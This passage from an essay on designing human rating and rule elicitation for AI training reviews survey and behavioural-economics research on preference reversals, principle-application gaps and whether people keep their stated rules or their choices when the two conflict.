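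A rule written in advance, such as "be thorough", favours more detail but doesn't specify how much, so its writer may be picturing three clauses or thirty. But the writer isn't looking at a count of nine against five, and may think more about what the tenant needs. One such rule would be to list every clause that could make the tenant lose their home or a month's rent, and no others. It favours the shorter reply if the extra clauses are trivial and the longer one if they include the notice clause. However, many raters wouldn't think of this rule until they had seen a bad reply, as with contempt in the café example.

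Joint and separate evaluation are less distinct in practice than in the experiments. Hsee and colleagues describe them as the ends of a continuum, because people who judge one option often remember others. A rater on their three-hundredth lease has some sense of what a full answer contains, and a user who asks two chatbots the same question compares the answers.

### Is a comparison more rational?

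Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable. Comparing two options gives people more information than seeing one alone, but he doesn't think this makes joint evaluation the rational standard. In separate evaluation, people may ignore something important because they can't judge it. In joint evaluation, they may give too much weight to something that is easy to compare but hardly affects their lives.

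The CD changers are a possible example. A post on the blog Conversable Economist points out that most people have no way of knowing whether they would hear the difference between 0.003% and 0.01% distortion. Telling them the range makes the better figure look good, but doesn't tell them whether they would hear the difference. Removing the reversal therefore shows that the two modes can be made to give the same answer, but not that the answer is right.

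Sometimes the comparison clearly corrects a mistake. In another of Sunstein's examples, inexperienced traders who saw only one package of baseball cards offered more for ten valuable cards than for the same ten plus three less valuable ones. Traders who saw both packages offered more for the thirteen, and they were right to, because the buyer can throw the extra cards away. Extra clauses in a summary are different because a tenant has to read them to find out that they don't matter.

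Marginal Revolution's post on Sunstein's paper (2018) suggests that even the larger dictionary might be worse most of the time, since it's heavier and slower to search. The post still favours having full information and trusting oneself to work out what matters, though it acknowledges that this may be a bias. The disagreement is about whether people can disregard a difference once they have seen it. A rater probably can if asked to consider whether the difference matters, but may not with 200 pairs to finish by the end of the day.

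Sunstein also argues that sellers can exploit both modes. When buyers see a product on its own, sellers can show them an intact cover or state poor sound quality as a figure they can't interpret. When buyers compare products, sellers can draw attention to a number that looks important. The *Marginal Revolution* post gives the hypothetical example of a computer screen advertised as showing 1.073 billion colours against a rival's 16.7 million, with less attention given to its shorter battery life, six hours against the rival's eight. Training a model to win comparisons similarly favours improvements that raters can see at a glance.

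Sunstein concludes that the best mode depends on the goal. A developer who wants to know how a reply will feel to a user has reason to show raters one reply at a time. Comparison is better for finding omissions that a user couldn't notice. Reflective endorsement requires more than either, because the rater also needs to know which differences matter. A developer could check this by reminding raters that the user will see only one reply, then asking whether they still care about the difference that decided their choice.

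Better information may not settle a conflict between values. In a 1992 experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, people considered settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they judged the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. Comparison made the extra $100 for themselves stand out, but a person who cares about equal treatment needn't regard the preference for the unequal split as a correction.

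### Moral dilemmas side by side

*If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2018) tested whether comparison changes moral judgments. Its 300 online participants imagined a runaway boxcar heading for a group of workers. In the "divert" version, a switch sends the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In the "drop" version, a switch opens a trapdoor and drops a large man in front of the boxcar, killing him but saving five workers. Among participants who saw only one version, 75.5% of those shown "divert" would divert the boxcar, and 41% of those shown "drop" would drop the man.

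A third group faced both emergencies at once, with time to use only one switch. Of this group, 45% would drop the man, 37.2% would do nothing, and 18.1% would divert the boxcar. Fewer people were likely to divert the boxcar because they had three options instead of two. Diverting it also meant leaving five other workers to die, so the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% doesn't purely reflect a different judgment of the same act.

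In a further experiment, people rated how moral each act was. Those who saw one version rated diverting 6.0 on average and dropping 5.0, on a ten-point scale. Those who compared the two leaned towards dropping as more moral, but only by 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5. This reversal is much smaller than the one in the choices.

Barak-Corren and colleagues attribute the shift to which principles people can put into words. "Save the most lives" supports dropping the man, and "never cause harm" supports doing nothing. Diverting the boxcar but refusing to drop the man fits the subtler principle that it's worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. In earlier research, most people who judged the two kinds of case differently couldn't state that principle. Drawing on previous work, Barak-Corren and colleagues expect people who compare options to look for a principle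 they "would endorse upon reflection".

Their experiments don't test that last step, since nobody showed participants both of their possible answers and asked which they stood by. Philosophers have defended the principle about means and side effects for decades, and some participants might have accepted it if someone had spelled it out. A view can be easy to state without being right, or without being what a person would endorse after hearing the alternatives.

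A pairwise choice may itself follow a rule rather than be a direct reaction to the two replies. Comparing the replies may lead the rater to look for a rule that separates them, and the quickest one to find may be crude, such as "more clauses are better". The rater may then be following an unwritten rule that they wouldn't have proposed if the developer had asked for one.

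## Do the rules people state match their judgments of particular cases?

When a rater states a rule, a developer needs to know how well it predicts the rater's judgments of actual cases. Survey researchers have studied this question for more than sixty years, mostly by asking Americans about democracy and race. They have usually found that people agree on general principles far more than on how to apply them. Their respondents judged political questions, not AI outputs, and in most of these studies the researchers didn't ask them which of their answers they would keep.

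### Principles and their applications

Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed a random 1% of registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They asked whether people agreed with five general statements, such as that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, and that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with each one.

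The interviewers also asked about ten specific cases derived from these principles, such as whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on a tax-funded project, and whether people should stop a Communist who legally won the election for mayor from taking office. Agreement didn't reach 90% on any of them, and on six, voters in both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity. Most Ann Arbor voters gave the answer that contradicted the principles in four cases, and most Tallahassee voters did so in six.

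Many individuals must have contradicted themselves, although percentages for a whole town can't prove this on their own. In Tallahassee, 42% said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. If about 95% of voters there accepted that minorities should be allowed to try to win majority support, as in the sample as a whole, at least 37% accepted the principle but rejected this application of it.

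A contradiction like this can come from a bad judgment of the case or from a rule that is too broad. Prothro and Grigg allowed that there might be good arguments for the answers they scored as undemocratic. Someone who wants only taxpayers to vote on taxes may have a considered exception in mind that the words "every citizen" exclude. The café rater's rule likewise made no exception for avoiding contempt. The ban on Black candidates is harder to defend as an exception, because excluding an unpopular group is what the principle is meant to prevent.

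In each of the ten cases, more educated voters were more likely to give answers that fitted the principles. Prothro and Grigg thought this was because these voters were more familiar with what the principles imply. If so, pointing out the implications might bring other people's judgments of cases closer to their rules. But it wouldn't remove every conflict, because about four in five of the highly educated voters still wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects.

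People's behaviour can fit the principles they state better than their answers about particular cases do. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor in Tallahassee, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct the campaign, though Prothro and Grigg suspected that this had more to do with apathy than conviction.

Later researchers found similar gaps in attitudes to race. Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae write in *The principle-implementation gap in attitudes towards racial inequality* that white Americans accept equality as an ideal but reject interventions designed to achieve it. Bobo reports in *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century* that by 1995, 96% of white Americans said Black and white children should go to the same schools. But their willingness to send their own children to an integrated school fell as the proportion of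 Black pupils rose.

Some measures exaggerate the gap. Rajasekar, Stewart and Hartmann (2024), in *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans’ Diversity Attitudes*, used two scales from 0 to 15 and found that Americans averaged 12.06 for supporting diversity in principle and 5.25 for supporting related policies. But people with no opinion on affirmative action scored zero on that question, the same as its opponents. The principle scale also included the importance of treating everyone equally, and some respondents may be applying that principle when they oppose racial preferences.

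For *Democracy Hypocrisy* (2024), Goldman, Drutman and Pocasangre interviewed the same Americans several times between 2017 and 2022. More than 80% called democracy a good system, but only 27% gave the pro-democracy answer every time across 30 questions, and only 8% did so when the researchers added scenarios in which a president acts alone. A perfect record is a very strict standard. If everyone had a 96% chance of giving the pro-democracy answer to each of the 30 questions, only about 29% would meet it.

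People's answers changed when the presidency changed hands, which is better evidence of inconsistency. Among the same Republicans, support for congressional oversight of the president rose from 65% in 2019, under Trump, to 92% in 2022, under Biden. Democrats' answers on oversight and media scrutiny differed by six points between the two presidencies. But most supporters of each man who rejected a strong leader bypassing Congress still thought their own president could be justified in acting without explicit constitutional authority. A principle of oversight isn't supposed to depend on who is president, so in this case the rule is probably closer to what people would endorse on reflection than their judgments of particular presidents are.

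People's judgments of particular cases sometimes match the principles they state. Dartmouth's *Americans Support Democratic Norms, Elected Officials Don’t* (2024) describes research in which both Democrats and Republicans strongly opposed anti-democratic actions. The size of the gap researchers find between principles and judgments depends partly on whether the cases set the principle against something else people want.

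### Why is it so easy to agree with a rule?

Most principles sound good on their own. Americans overwhelmingly say they value democracy and free expression, but these answers often don't predict their political behaviour, according to the researcher Erik Nisbet (quoted in Northwestern University, 2026). He and a colleague therefore had people choose between pairs of hypothetical countries, which made them give up some of one good thing to get more of another.

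People may also agree without thinking much about the statement. The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued in 1991 that answering a survey question well requires understanding it, searching one's memory, forming a judgment, and matching that judgment to the available answers. People who are tired or bored, or who find the question hard, often skip some of this work and give an answer that seems good enough. Krosnick called this satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. One form is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In a 1999 review, Krosnick reported that across ten studies an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite.

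Rating scales also let raters avoid choosing between values. A rater who scores values one at a time can call honesty, kindness, safety and brevity all "very important", and a developer can't tell from those scores what to do when they conflict. Ranking forces the rater to put one first. But a ranking can't show that two values matter equally, or that the rater doesn't care about any of them, and it may suggest a strict priority where the rater would decide case by case.

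Some people have no opinion to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the changes should have added up over the longer period.

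Converse's explanation was that some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered more or less at random. If 30% never change their answer and the other 70% pick one of two answers at random each time, 65% will give the same answer in two interviews (30% plus half of 70%), however long the gap between them. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, Converse estimated that under 20% of people had real opinions. He called the other answers non-attitudes.

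The same figures also fit Christopher Achen's 1975 argument that vague questions caused much of the instability. Suppose everyone has a steady leaning and gives the answer that fits it 77% of the time. A person's two answers will then match 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of the time, again regardless of the gap between them. On Converse's account, most people have no view to discover, whereas on Achen's they have one that a researcher could find by asking several better questions. Either way, a single answer is weak evidence of what a person thinks. In some experiments, the experimenter secretly reversed a moral statement that people had just agreed with, and people even defended the reversed version.

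### Voting on principles for an AI

These problems matter most when people vote on rules someone else has written. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 Americans could propose principles, but they mostly voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Anthropic reported broad consensus on most statements. Some of that consensus was probably real, but the format would have produced some even without real agreement.

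Suppose 30% of voters agree with every statement they see, and the other 70% think about each one. A principle that 80% of the thoughtful voters accept will get 30% + 56% = 86% of the vote. A principle that splits the thoughtful voters evenly will get 65%, which looks like a comfortable majority. If the organisers showed the opposite of the first principle to another, similar group, it would get 30% + 14% = 44%. Support for the first principle and its opposite adds up to 130%, and the extra 30 points come from the people who agree with everything.

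Voters can also approve principles that conflict. Many people would accept both that an AI should tell users the truth even when it hurts and that it should never make users feel worse about themselves. Each could easily pass in a separate vote, but together they wouldn't help an AI judge choose between the two café replies. The organisers could detect such conflicts by following each popular principle with a case in which applying it has a drawback, then asking whether the voter still supports it.

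Spec-first elicitation avoids acquiescence if raters write their own rules, because they aren't shown a rule to agree with. They can still put in little effort and write something like "be honest and helpful", and a rater with no view about frankness may invent one because the developer asked. A "pass" option helps only if raters are willing to use it.

### Which survey formats predict real votes?

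Until 2003, some Swiss towns held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet that briefly described each applicant, then accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto used these votes to test five survey formats in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015). In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens of the same towns and randomly assigned each to one format. Each person completed ten tasks with invented applicants who varied in age, sex, country of origin, education, language skills and other details from the leaflets. The researchers analysed the answers of people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

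Origin mattered most in the real referendums. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The researchers estimated 21 such effects from the votes and compared them with those estimated from each survey format.

| Survey format | Average error, in points | Largest error, in points | People who accepted every applicant |
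|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in prose, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| One applicant in prose, accept or reject | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 | 70% |

Showing two applicants together worked best, although the voters had judged them one at a time. The format that described a single applicant in prose looked most like the official leaflet, but people who saw it showed no clear bias by origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think pairs worked better mainly because comparing applicants made people pay more attention. People who saw pairs spent about 60% longer on the tasks but didn't complain more about the survey's length or difficulty. They were also less likely to accept everyone, a form of satisficing. Random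 assignment should have spread any people who sincerely wanted to accept every applicant evenly across the formats.

The comparison may also have made details such as language skills easier to judge, just as comparing Hsee's dictionaries made their number of entries easier to judge. The study wasn't designed to separate the two explanations.

This is good evidence for showing raters two outputs at once, but weaker evidence for making them choose one. People who had to choose reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants well, but greatly overstated the advantage of having lived in Switzerland for a long time. A developer could try the format that did best, showing two replies side by side and asking whether each is acceptable. This would also record when a rater rejects both.

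Even the best survey format implied that voters would reject only 21% of applicants, when they rejected 37% in the referendums. The survey measured the relative importance of applicants' features more accurately than the overall level of support, which is a reason to be careful when a rater judges something "acceptable" too.

The choice of respondents also mattered. When Hainmueller and colleagues gave the forced-choice format to students and staff at a university in Zurich, the average error rose to 7 points and the largest to 28. These participants did not penalize Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. A developer that improves the format may still get the wrong answer if its raters are unlike the people whose views it wants to measure.

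### Behaviour is not endorsement

The Swiss study measured success by how closely people's survey answers matched their town's past votes. Those votes involved strong discrimination by origin, which the Swiss constitution prohibits, so the most successful survey format was the one that best reproduced that discrimination. After seeing the pattern, some voters might defend their decisions and others might be ashamed of them. Neither the secret ballots nor a survey that predicts them can show how many voters would react each way.

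The format in which the discrimination didn't show up isn't better evidence of what people endorse, since its respondents may just have been clicking "accept". To find out what voters endorse, the researchers would have needed to show them that two applicants differed only in origin, remind them that they had treated the two differently, and ask whether they stood by that.

People can also knowingly want a rule for everyone and an exception for themselves. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes studies in which people said a self-driving car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, but that they would rather buy one that put the occupants first. Sales figures would reflect the preference for putting occupants first. A regulator deciding how all cars should behave might reasonably care more about the preference for equal treatment, and so might a developer whose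 model will answer millions of people besides the rater.

### When the preferred answer isn't on the list

Three of the researchers behind those car studies also worked on the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should save when it couldn't save everyone. Each time, users chose between two accidents whose possible victims differed in number, age, sex, social status and other features. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. The results suggested that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old and women over men, among other preferences.

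In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that users could not say that a car should ignore such features. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain directly how developers should program the cars. When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When a separate group could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

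These answers don't have to conflict. Someone may want cars to ignore sex, yet choose to save the woman if the victims differ in nothing else. But a developer who collected only the forced choices would see about 88% of people choosing the woman. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score gap of 2, whether or not those people strongly believed the car should favour women. Raters who see two nearly identical AI replies, one slightly longer, may likewise use length as a tie-breaker without thinking it should count.

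Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that Bigman and Gray's wording favoured equality. The first two options openly mentioned killing one group to save the other, while the third was described only as treating their lives equally. It could just as accurately have been worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

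Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second study, where the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted it to ignore social status. The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. So the original wording inflated support for equal treatment, but most of that support remained when the option was described more bluntly.

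In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked people which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, while the other's also depended on people's age, sex and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first. This resembles the delegation test for raters, because participants chose a policy for future cases they hadn't seen.

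Awad and colleagues also had evidence from the Moral Machine itself. After 13 decisions, users could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The site set each slider to a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on those decisions. Users could then move the sliders, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. More than 99% of users who saw the page moved at least one slider, which left 585,531 users to analyse.

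Their corrected answers mostly agreed with the overall results from the choices. Users still favoured saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. For the four preferences that had been weak in the choices, including the one for women, the most common slider position was equality. The only clear gap was on social status, where users favoured high-status people in their choices but mostly set the sliders to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on this bias.

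The sliders come closer to a reconciliation test than anything else in this dispute, since users saw a principle inferred from their choices and could correct it. But they couldn't see which choices produced the estimate, and 13 decisions can't measure nine preferences accurately. Someone who moved a slider may have been correcting a bad estimate rather than changing their mind. The sliders' starting positions may also have influenced the result, as the size of the prize influenced the prices Lichtenstein and Slovic's students put on bets.

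The results still conflict on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and the elderly treated equally, while Moral Machine users favoured the young both in their choices and on the sliders. Awad and colleagues accept that people may hold "fragmented, inconsistent preferences" and that each method brings out a different part of them. Neither group of researchers showed people both answers and asked them to resolve the conflict.

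### The case that comes first

A rater who writes rules after judging several cases can draw on those judgments, but the order of the cases can affect the rules. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. All three groups' judgments changed with the order, by similar amounts. The order also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

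The boxcar dilemmas suggest how this could happen. Someone who first condemns dropping a man in front of the boxcar may, for consistency, also condemn switching it to a track where it kills one worker, and then has no need for a principle that separates the two acts. Someone who starts with the switch may approve of using it, then recoil from dropping the man. They need a reason for the difference, and can find one in the principle about means and side effects. Each person ends up with a rule that fits their judgments, and may sincerely endorse it.

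Giving people time to think may not do much to reduce order and framing effects. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), these effects were no smaller when the researchers made participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario or other ways of describing it. A researcher who wants raters to reflect on a conflict probably has to show them the other versions, since a general reminder to consider them wasn't enough.

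In the café example, then, a rater who first sees a contemptuous reply might write a rule about respect, while one who first sees a cheerful reply that never mentions the twelve seats might write a rule about candour. Asking for rules before showing any replies keeps the developer's first example from influencing them, but the rater will probably still imagine some example, and the developer won't know which. To check whether the first example affects the rules, the developer can collect them from several groups of raters, some before they see any replies and the others after they see the same replies in different orders. If a clause about contempt appears only when the contemptuous reply came first, the developer should ask the other groups whether they would add it.

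## When a person's rule and choice conflict, which do they keep?

The survey researchers found many gaps between people's principles and their judgments, but they seldom showed people both and asked which to keep. Economists have been asking this since the 1960s, mostly with lotteries. Their rules are axioms, formal requirements that they treat as marks of rational choice. For example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. People often correct a choice that breaks a simple axiom, but when a choice breaks a principle of fairness, they more often give up the principle. Hardly anyone has tried this with rules for an AI, so we have to infer which pattern raters would follow.

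### Paying people to pick a rule

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports the most complete experiment. Its 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first looked at six axioms, each shown as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries paying between $0 and $30. For each axiom, participants decided whether to let the rule make certain choices for them or to make those choices themselves, which is a small version of the delegation test. Any decision in the experiment could determine their pay, so signing up for a bad rule could cost them money.

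Participants also saw the opposite of each axiom, on a separate screen and in random order. Under the opposite of the example above, if you choose A over B and B over C, you get C rather than A. Someone who signs up for any rule an experimenter offers would sign up for these too, but participants signed up for the axioms about 85% of the time and for their opposites about 10%.

Participants then made 33 lottery choices, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had adapted from earlier experiments in which many people broke the axioms. In the last stage, they saw each of their conflicts on a separate screen, with the rule next to the choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both, or leave everything as it was.

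### One conflict from start to finish

Transitivity is the axiom about A, B and C. One set of lotteries in the experiment's online appendix tests it:

- A pays $20 with a 40% chance and $6 otherwise.
- B pays $11 with a 70% chance and $0.50 otherwise.
- C pays $8 for certain.

A student might endorse transitivity before seeing any of these options. In the second stage, the student takes A over B because A has both the bigger prize and the better worst case. The student then takes B over C, hoping for the $11, and later takes C over A for the certain $8. Each choice makes some sense, but together they violate transitivity.

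In the last stage, the student sees all three choices on one screen, matched to the rule's coloured circles, with an explanation that the rule would have picked A over C. The student can drop the rule or reverse any one of the three choices to break the cycle. Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choice as a mistake if the student switches to A, and count signing up for the rule as the mistake if the student drops it. They trust the later answer more because the student has lost no information and has learned how the rule applies to these lotteries.

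Participants who had adopted transitivity as a rule broke it 41 times, but only nine of those violations came from sets of three lotteries. In those nine, participants changed a choice five times, dropped the rule twice and did nothing twice. The other 32 came from a list of questions that compared one gamble with sure payments rising from $14 to $16.50, and nobody dropped the rule over any of them. Someone who takes a sure $14.50 over the gamble, then takes the gamble over a sure $15, probably made a mistake or was nearly indifferent.

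### What people did with 468 conflicts

| Axiom | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed choice to fit | Dropped rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third option doesn't change which of two you pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | A over B and B over C means A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | You make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
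| Branch independence | Changing a part that two lotteries share doesn't change which you pick | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries equally with a third doesn't change which you pick | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | You take the lottery with the better chance at every level of prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the six | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

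(In the remaining conflicts, people made some other change, such as altering a choice in a way that still broke the rule.)

When people resolved a conflict by either changing the choice or dropping the rule, they changed the choice 79% of the time. The overall figures understate this tendency because the experiment had four dominance questions and only one on branch independence. If each axiom counts equally, participants changed their choices in 57% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 7%.

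The last row shows how much of this might be a general habit of deferring to rules. People who had accepted one of the silly opposites and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in a fifth of all conflicts, or 36% of the conflicts they resolved. That 36% is high for rules hardly anyone would defend, but it's less than half the figure for the real axioms.

More than a third of conflicts stayed unresolved. Some participants were probably tired, since they faced six conflicts on average and could face as many as 22. They left 31% of conflicts alone the first time an axiom came up and 40% the last time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using the rule, the share rose from 33% to 65%, which is unlikely to be chance. But leaving a conflict alone can also be a considered answer.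 The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler have argued that a person whose rule conflicts with a single decision doesn't have to abandon either in general.

Participants saw some value in the exercise. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked them to rank the axioms they had selected against a $1 bonus, and 46% would give up the dollar to have their reconsidered choices count for at least one axiom.

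People who had endorsed an axiom were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't endorsed it, a difference that could be chance. This is awkward for a developer, because a rater's rule may barely predict which replies the rater will pick and still be what the rater goes back to when the rule and the choice conflict.

### Arguments for breaking the rule

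Economists had reached a different conclusion in the 1970s, mainly about independence. One pair of questions in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment shows how choices can violate it. The first question offers $10 for certain or an 80% chance of $13.50. The second offers a 25% chance of $10 or a 20% chance of $13.50. The second question is the same as the first, except that people have only a one-in-four chance of getting to play, so independence requires the same answer to both. Many people choose the certain $10 in the first and the chance of $13.50 in the second.

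The economist Maurice Allais, who devised the best-known problem of this type, thought answers that broke the axioms were reasonable. Leonard Savage, who based his theory of rational choice on the axioms, reconsidered one of his own preferences that broke them. He reversed it and wrote that in doing so he had "corrected an error".

In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked 29 people questions like these, then gave each person an argument against the answers they had chosen. Few people changed their answers. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Humphrey and Kruse repeated the study with many more people in 2024 and 2025, and again most participants kept choices that broke the axiom.

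Nielsen and Rehbeck's data on independence are closer to this than their headline result suggests. In the pair of questions above, 37 participants broke the axiom after endorsing it. Eleven of them changed their choices to fit the axiom, four dropped it, and 21 left the conflict in place. They also ran an online version with 500 people that covered only independence and its opposite. In conflicts with the axiom, people changed their choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. In conflicts with its opposite, the figures were 31% and 22%. So for independence, what people did in the last stage barely depended on the content of the rule.

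Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students answered essentially the same question in two forms, one simple and one broken into stages. When their answers differed, the researchers pointed this out and let them reconsider, without presenting any axiom as a general rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: on average, students moved towards what the independence axiom requires. So people sometimes make their choices more consistent even when nobody gives them a rule to follow. But the conflict was between two choices, so the study can't show how much weight the students would have given to a rule of their own.

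### Did the experiment favour rules?

Benjamin and his co-authors suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design made the axioms look too good. An axiom shown among absurd rules seems sensible by contrast, and a diagram of coloured circles doesn't show why anyone might want to break it. Herweg and colleagues therefore left out the axioms' opposites and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. They also let all participants review all their choices under an axiom at once, whether or not they had broken it.

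On average, 61% of the 237 students in Bonn chose a given axiom, down from about 85%. Support for branch independence fell the most, from 82% to 40%. The wording and the participants had also changed, so the missing opposites may not explain the whole drop.

Herweg and colleagues also chose lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms, which is regret. In one set, a single draw settles what every lottery pays:

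| | 40% of draws | 30% of draws | 30% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Second lottery | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Third lottery | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone choosing between the first two may take the second, to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. Between the second and third, they may take the third, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9. Between the third and first, they may take the first, to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. These choices form a circle, as the earlier student's did, but here the same reason explains every choice. In a 1991 experiment with half these payoffs, in pounds, 21% of 100 people made choices that formed this circle.

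Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and choosing in line with it. They called it intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either description were intentional.

Much of the gap between this result and the earlier one comes from which people each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had endorsed an axiom and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never endorsed the axiom, most of whom continued to reject it. The broader group is the right one for asking whether an axiom is a good standard of rationality, but the narrower group is the relevant one here because a rater who never stated a rule has no conflict to resolve.

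When Herweg and colleagues limited the analysis to people who had accepted the axiom, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, to 13% for dominance, 43% for transitivity, 45% for consistency and 63% for branch independence. Only the dominance result was clearly different from an even split. So once people can see a reason to break a rule they accepted, the strong preference for rules that Nielsen and Rehbeck found mostly disappears, though they don't strongly prefer their choices either.

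Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study also offers some evidence about who keeps the rule. Participants were given ten puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the rule. People who changed their choices also made their first click sooner, after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped the rule.

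Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that quick answers can signal a strong preference. They can also come from people who found the lotteries confusing and were glad to hand the decision over to the rule. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and switched all of them to what the rule would pick. A rater who can't decide between two replies might likewise fall back on a rule, which could well be sensible but is different from having thought about the rule and found it right.

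### Rules that are hard to apply

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data one axiom at a time. They tested whether people changed their choices to fit each axiom more often than to fit its opposite. People did so for independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, but for the other four axioms the difference could have been chance.

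Bayle and colleagues conclude that their results don't support treating violations of those four axioms as mistakes. This seems too strong for the consistency axiom. Participants corrected 79% of their conflicts with it and never dropped it. The comparison failed because so few people accepted the opposite rule that there were only seven conflicts to compare with, and Bayle and colleagues say that this axiom needs a larger sample.

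They then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online, having registered their analysis in advance. In a typical question, people choose between a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10. Adding a 20% chance of $7 shouldn't matter, since it is plainly worse than a 20% chance of $10, but it makes the $10 lottery look better, and some people switch to the $10 lottery.

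The original result held up but was much weaker. People corrected an average of 21% of their conflicts with the axiom by changing a choice, compared with 7% of their conflicts with its opposite. The laboratory figures, calculated the same way, were 71% and 17%. Once again, signing up for the axiom made no difference. People who had signed up broke it in 18% of their choices, compared with 19% for people who hadn't.

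The sign-ups themselves look doubtful. In the new experiment, 78% of people signed up for the axiom and 51% for its opposite, so at least 29% signed up for both. This looks like the acquiescence that survey researchers worry about, and it happened even though the decision could affect people's pay. If someone accepted a rule in passing, it should carry little weight against a choice they thought about.

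Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of rules they can easily follow and miss violations of rules they can't. Dominance is the best example. One question in the original experiment offered these two lotteries, shown here with the chance of each prize in brackets:

| Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|
| $1.25 (10%) | $1.25 (5%) |
| $9 (5%) | $1.50 (5%) |
| $9.75 (85%) | $9.75 (90%) |

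Option B dominates option A, meaning it is at least as good at every payoff level. Both give a 90% chance of $9 or more, but B gives a higher chance of the top prize and a lower chance of the bottom one. However, A seems much better when the two are compared across the middle row. Of the 59 people who endorsed the dominance rule and then chose A, only 20 switched to B after seeing an explanation. Eleven gave up the rule, and 27 left the conflict unresolved.

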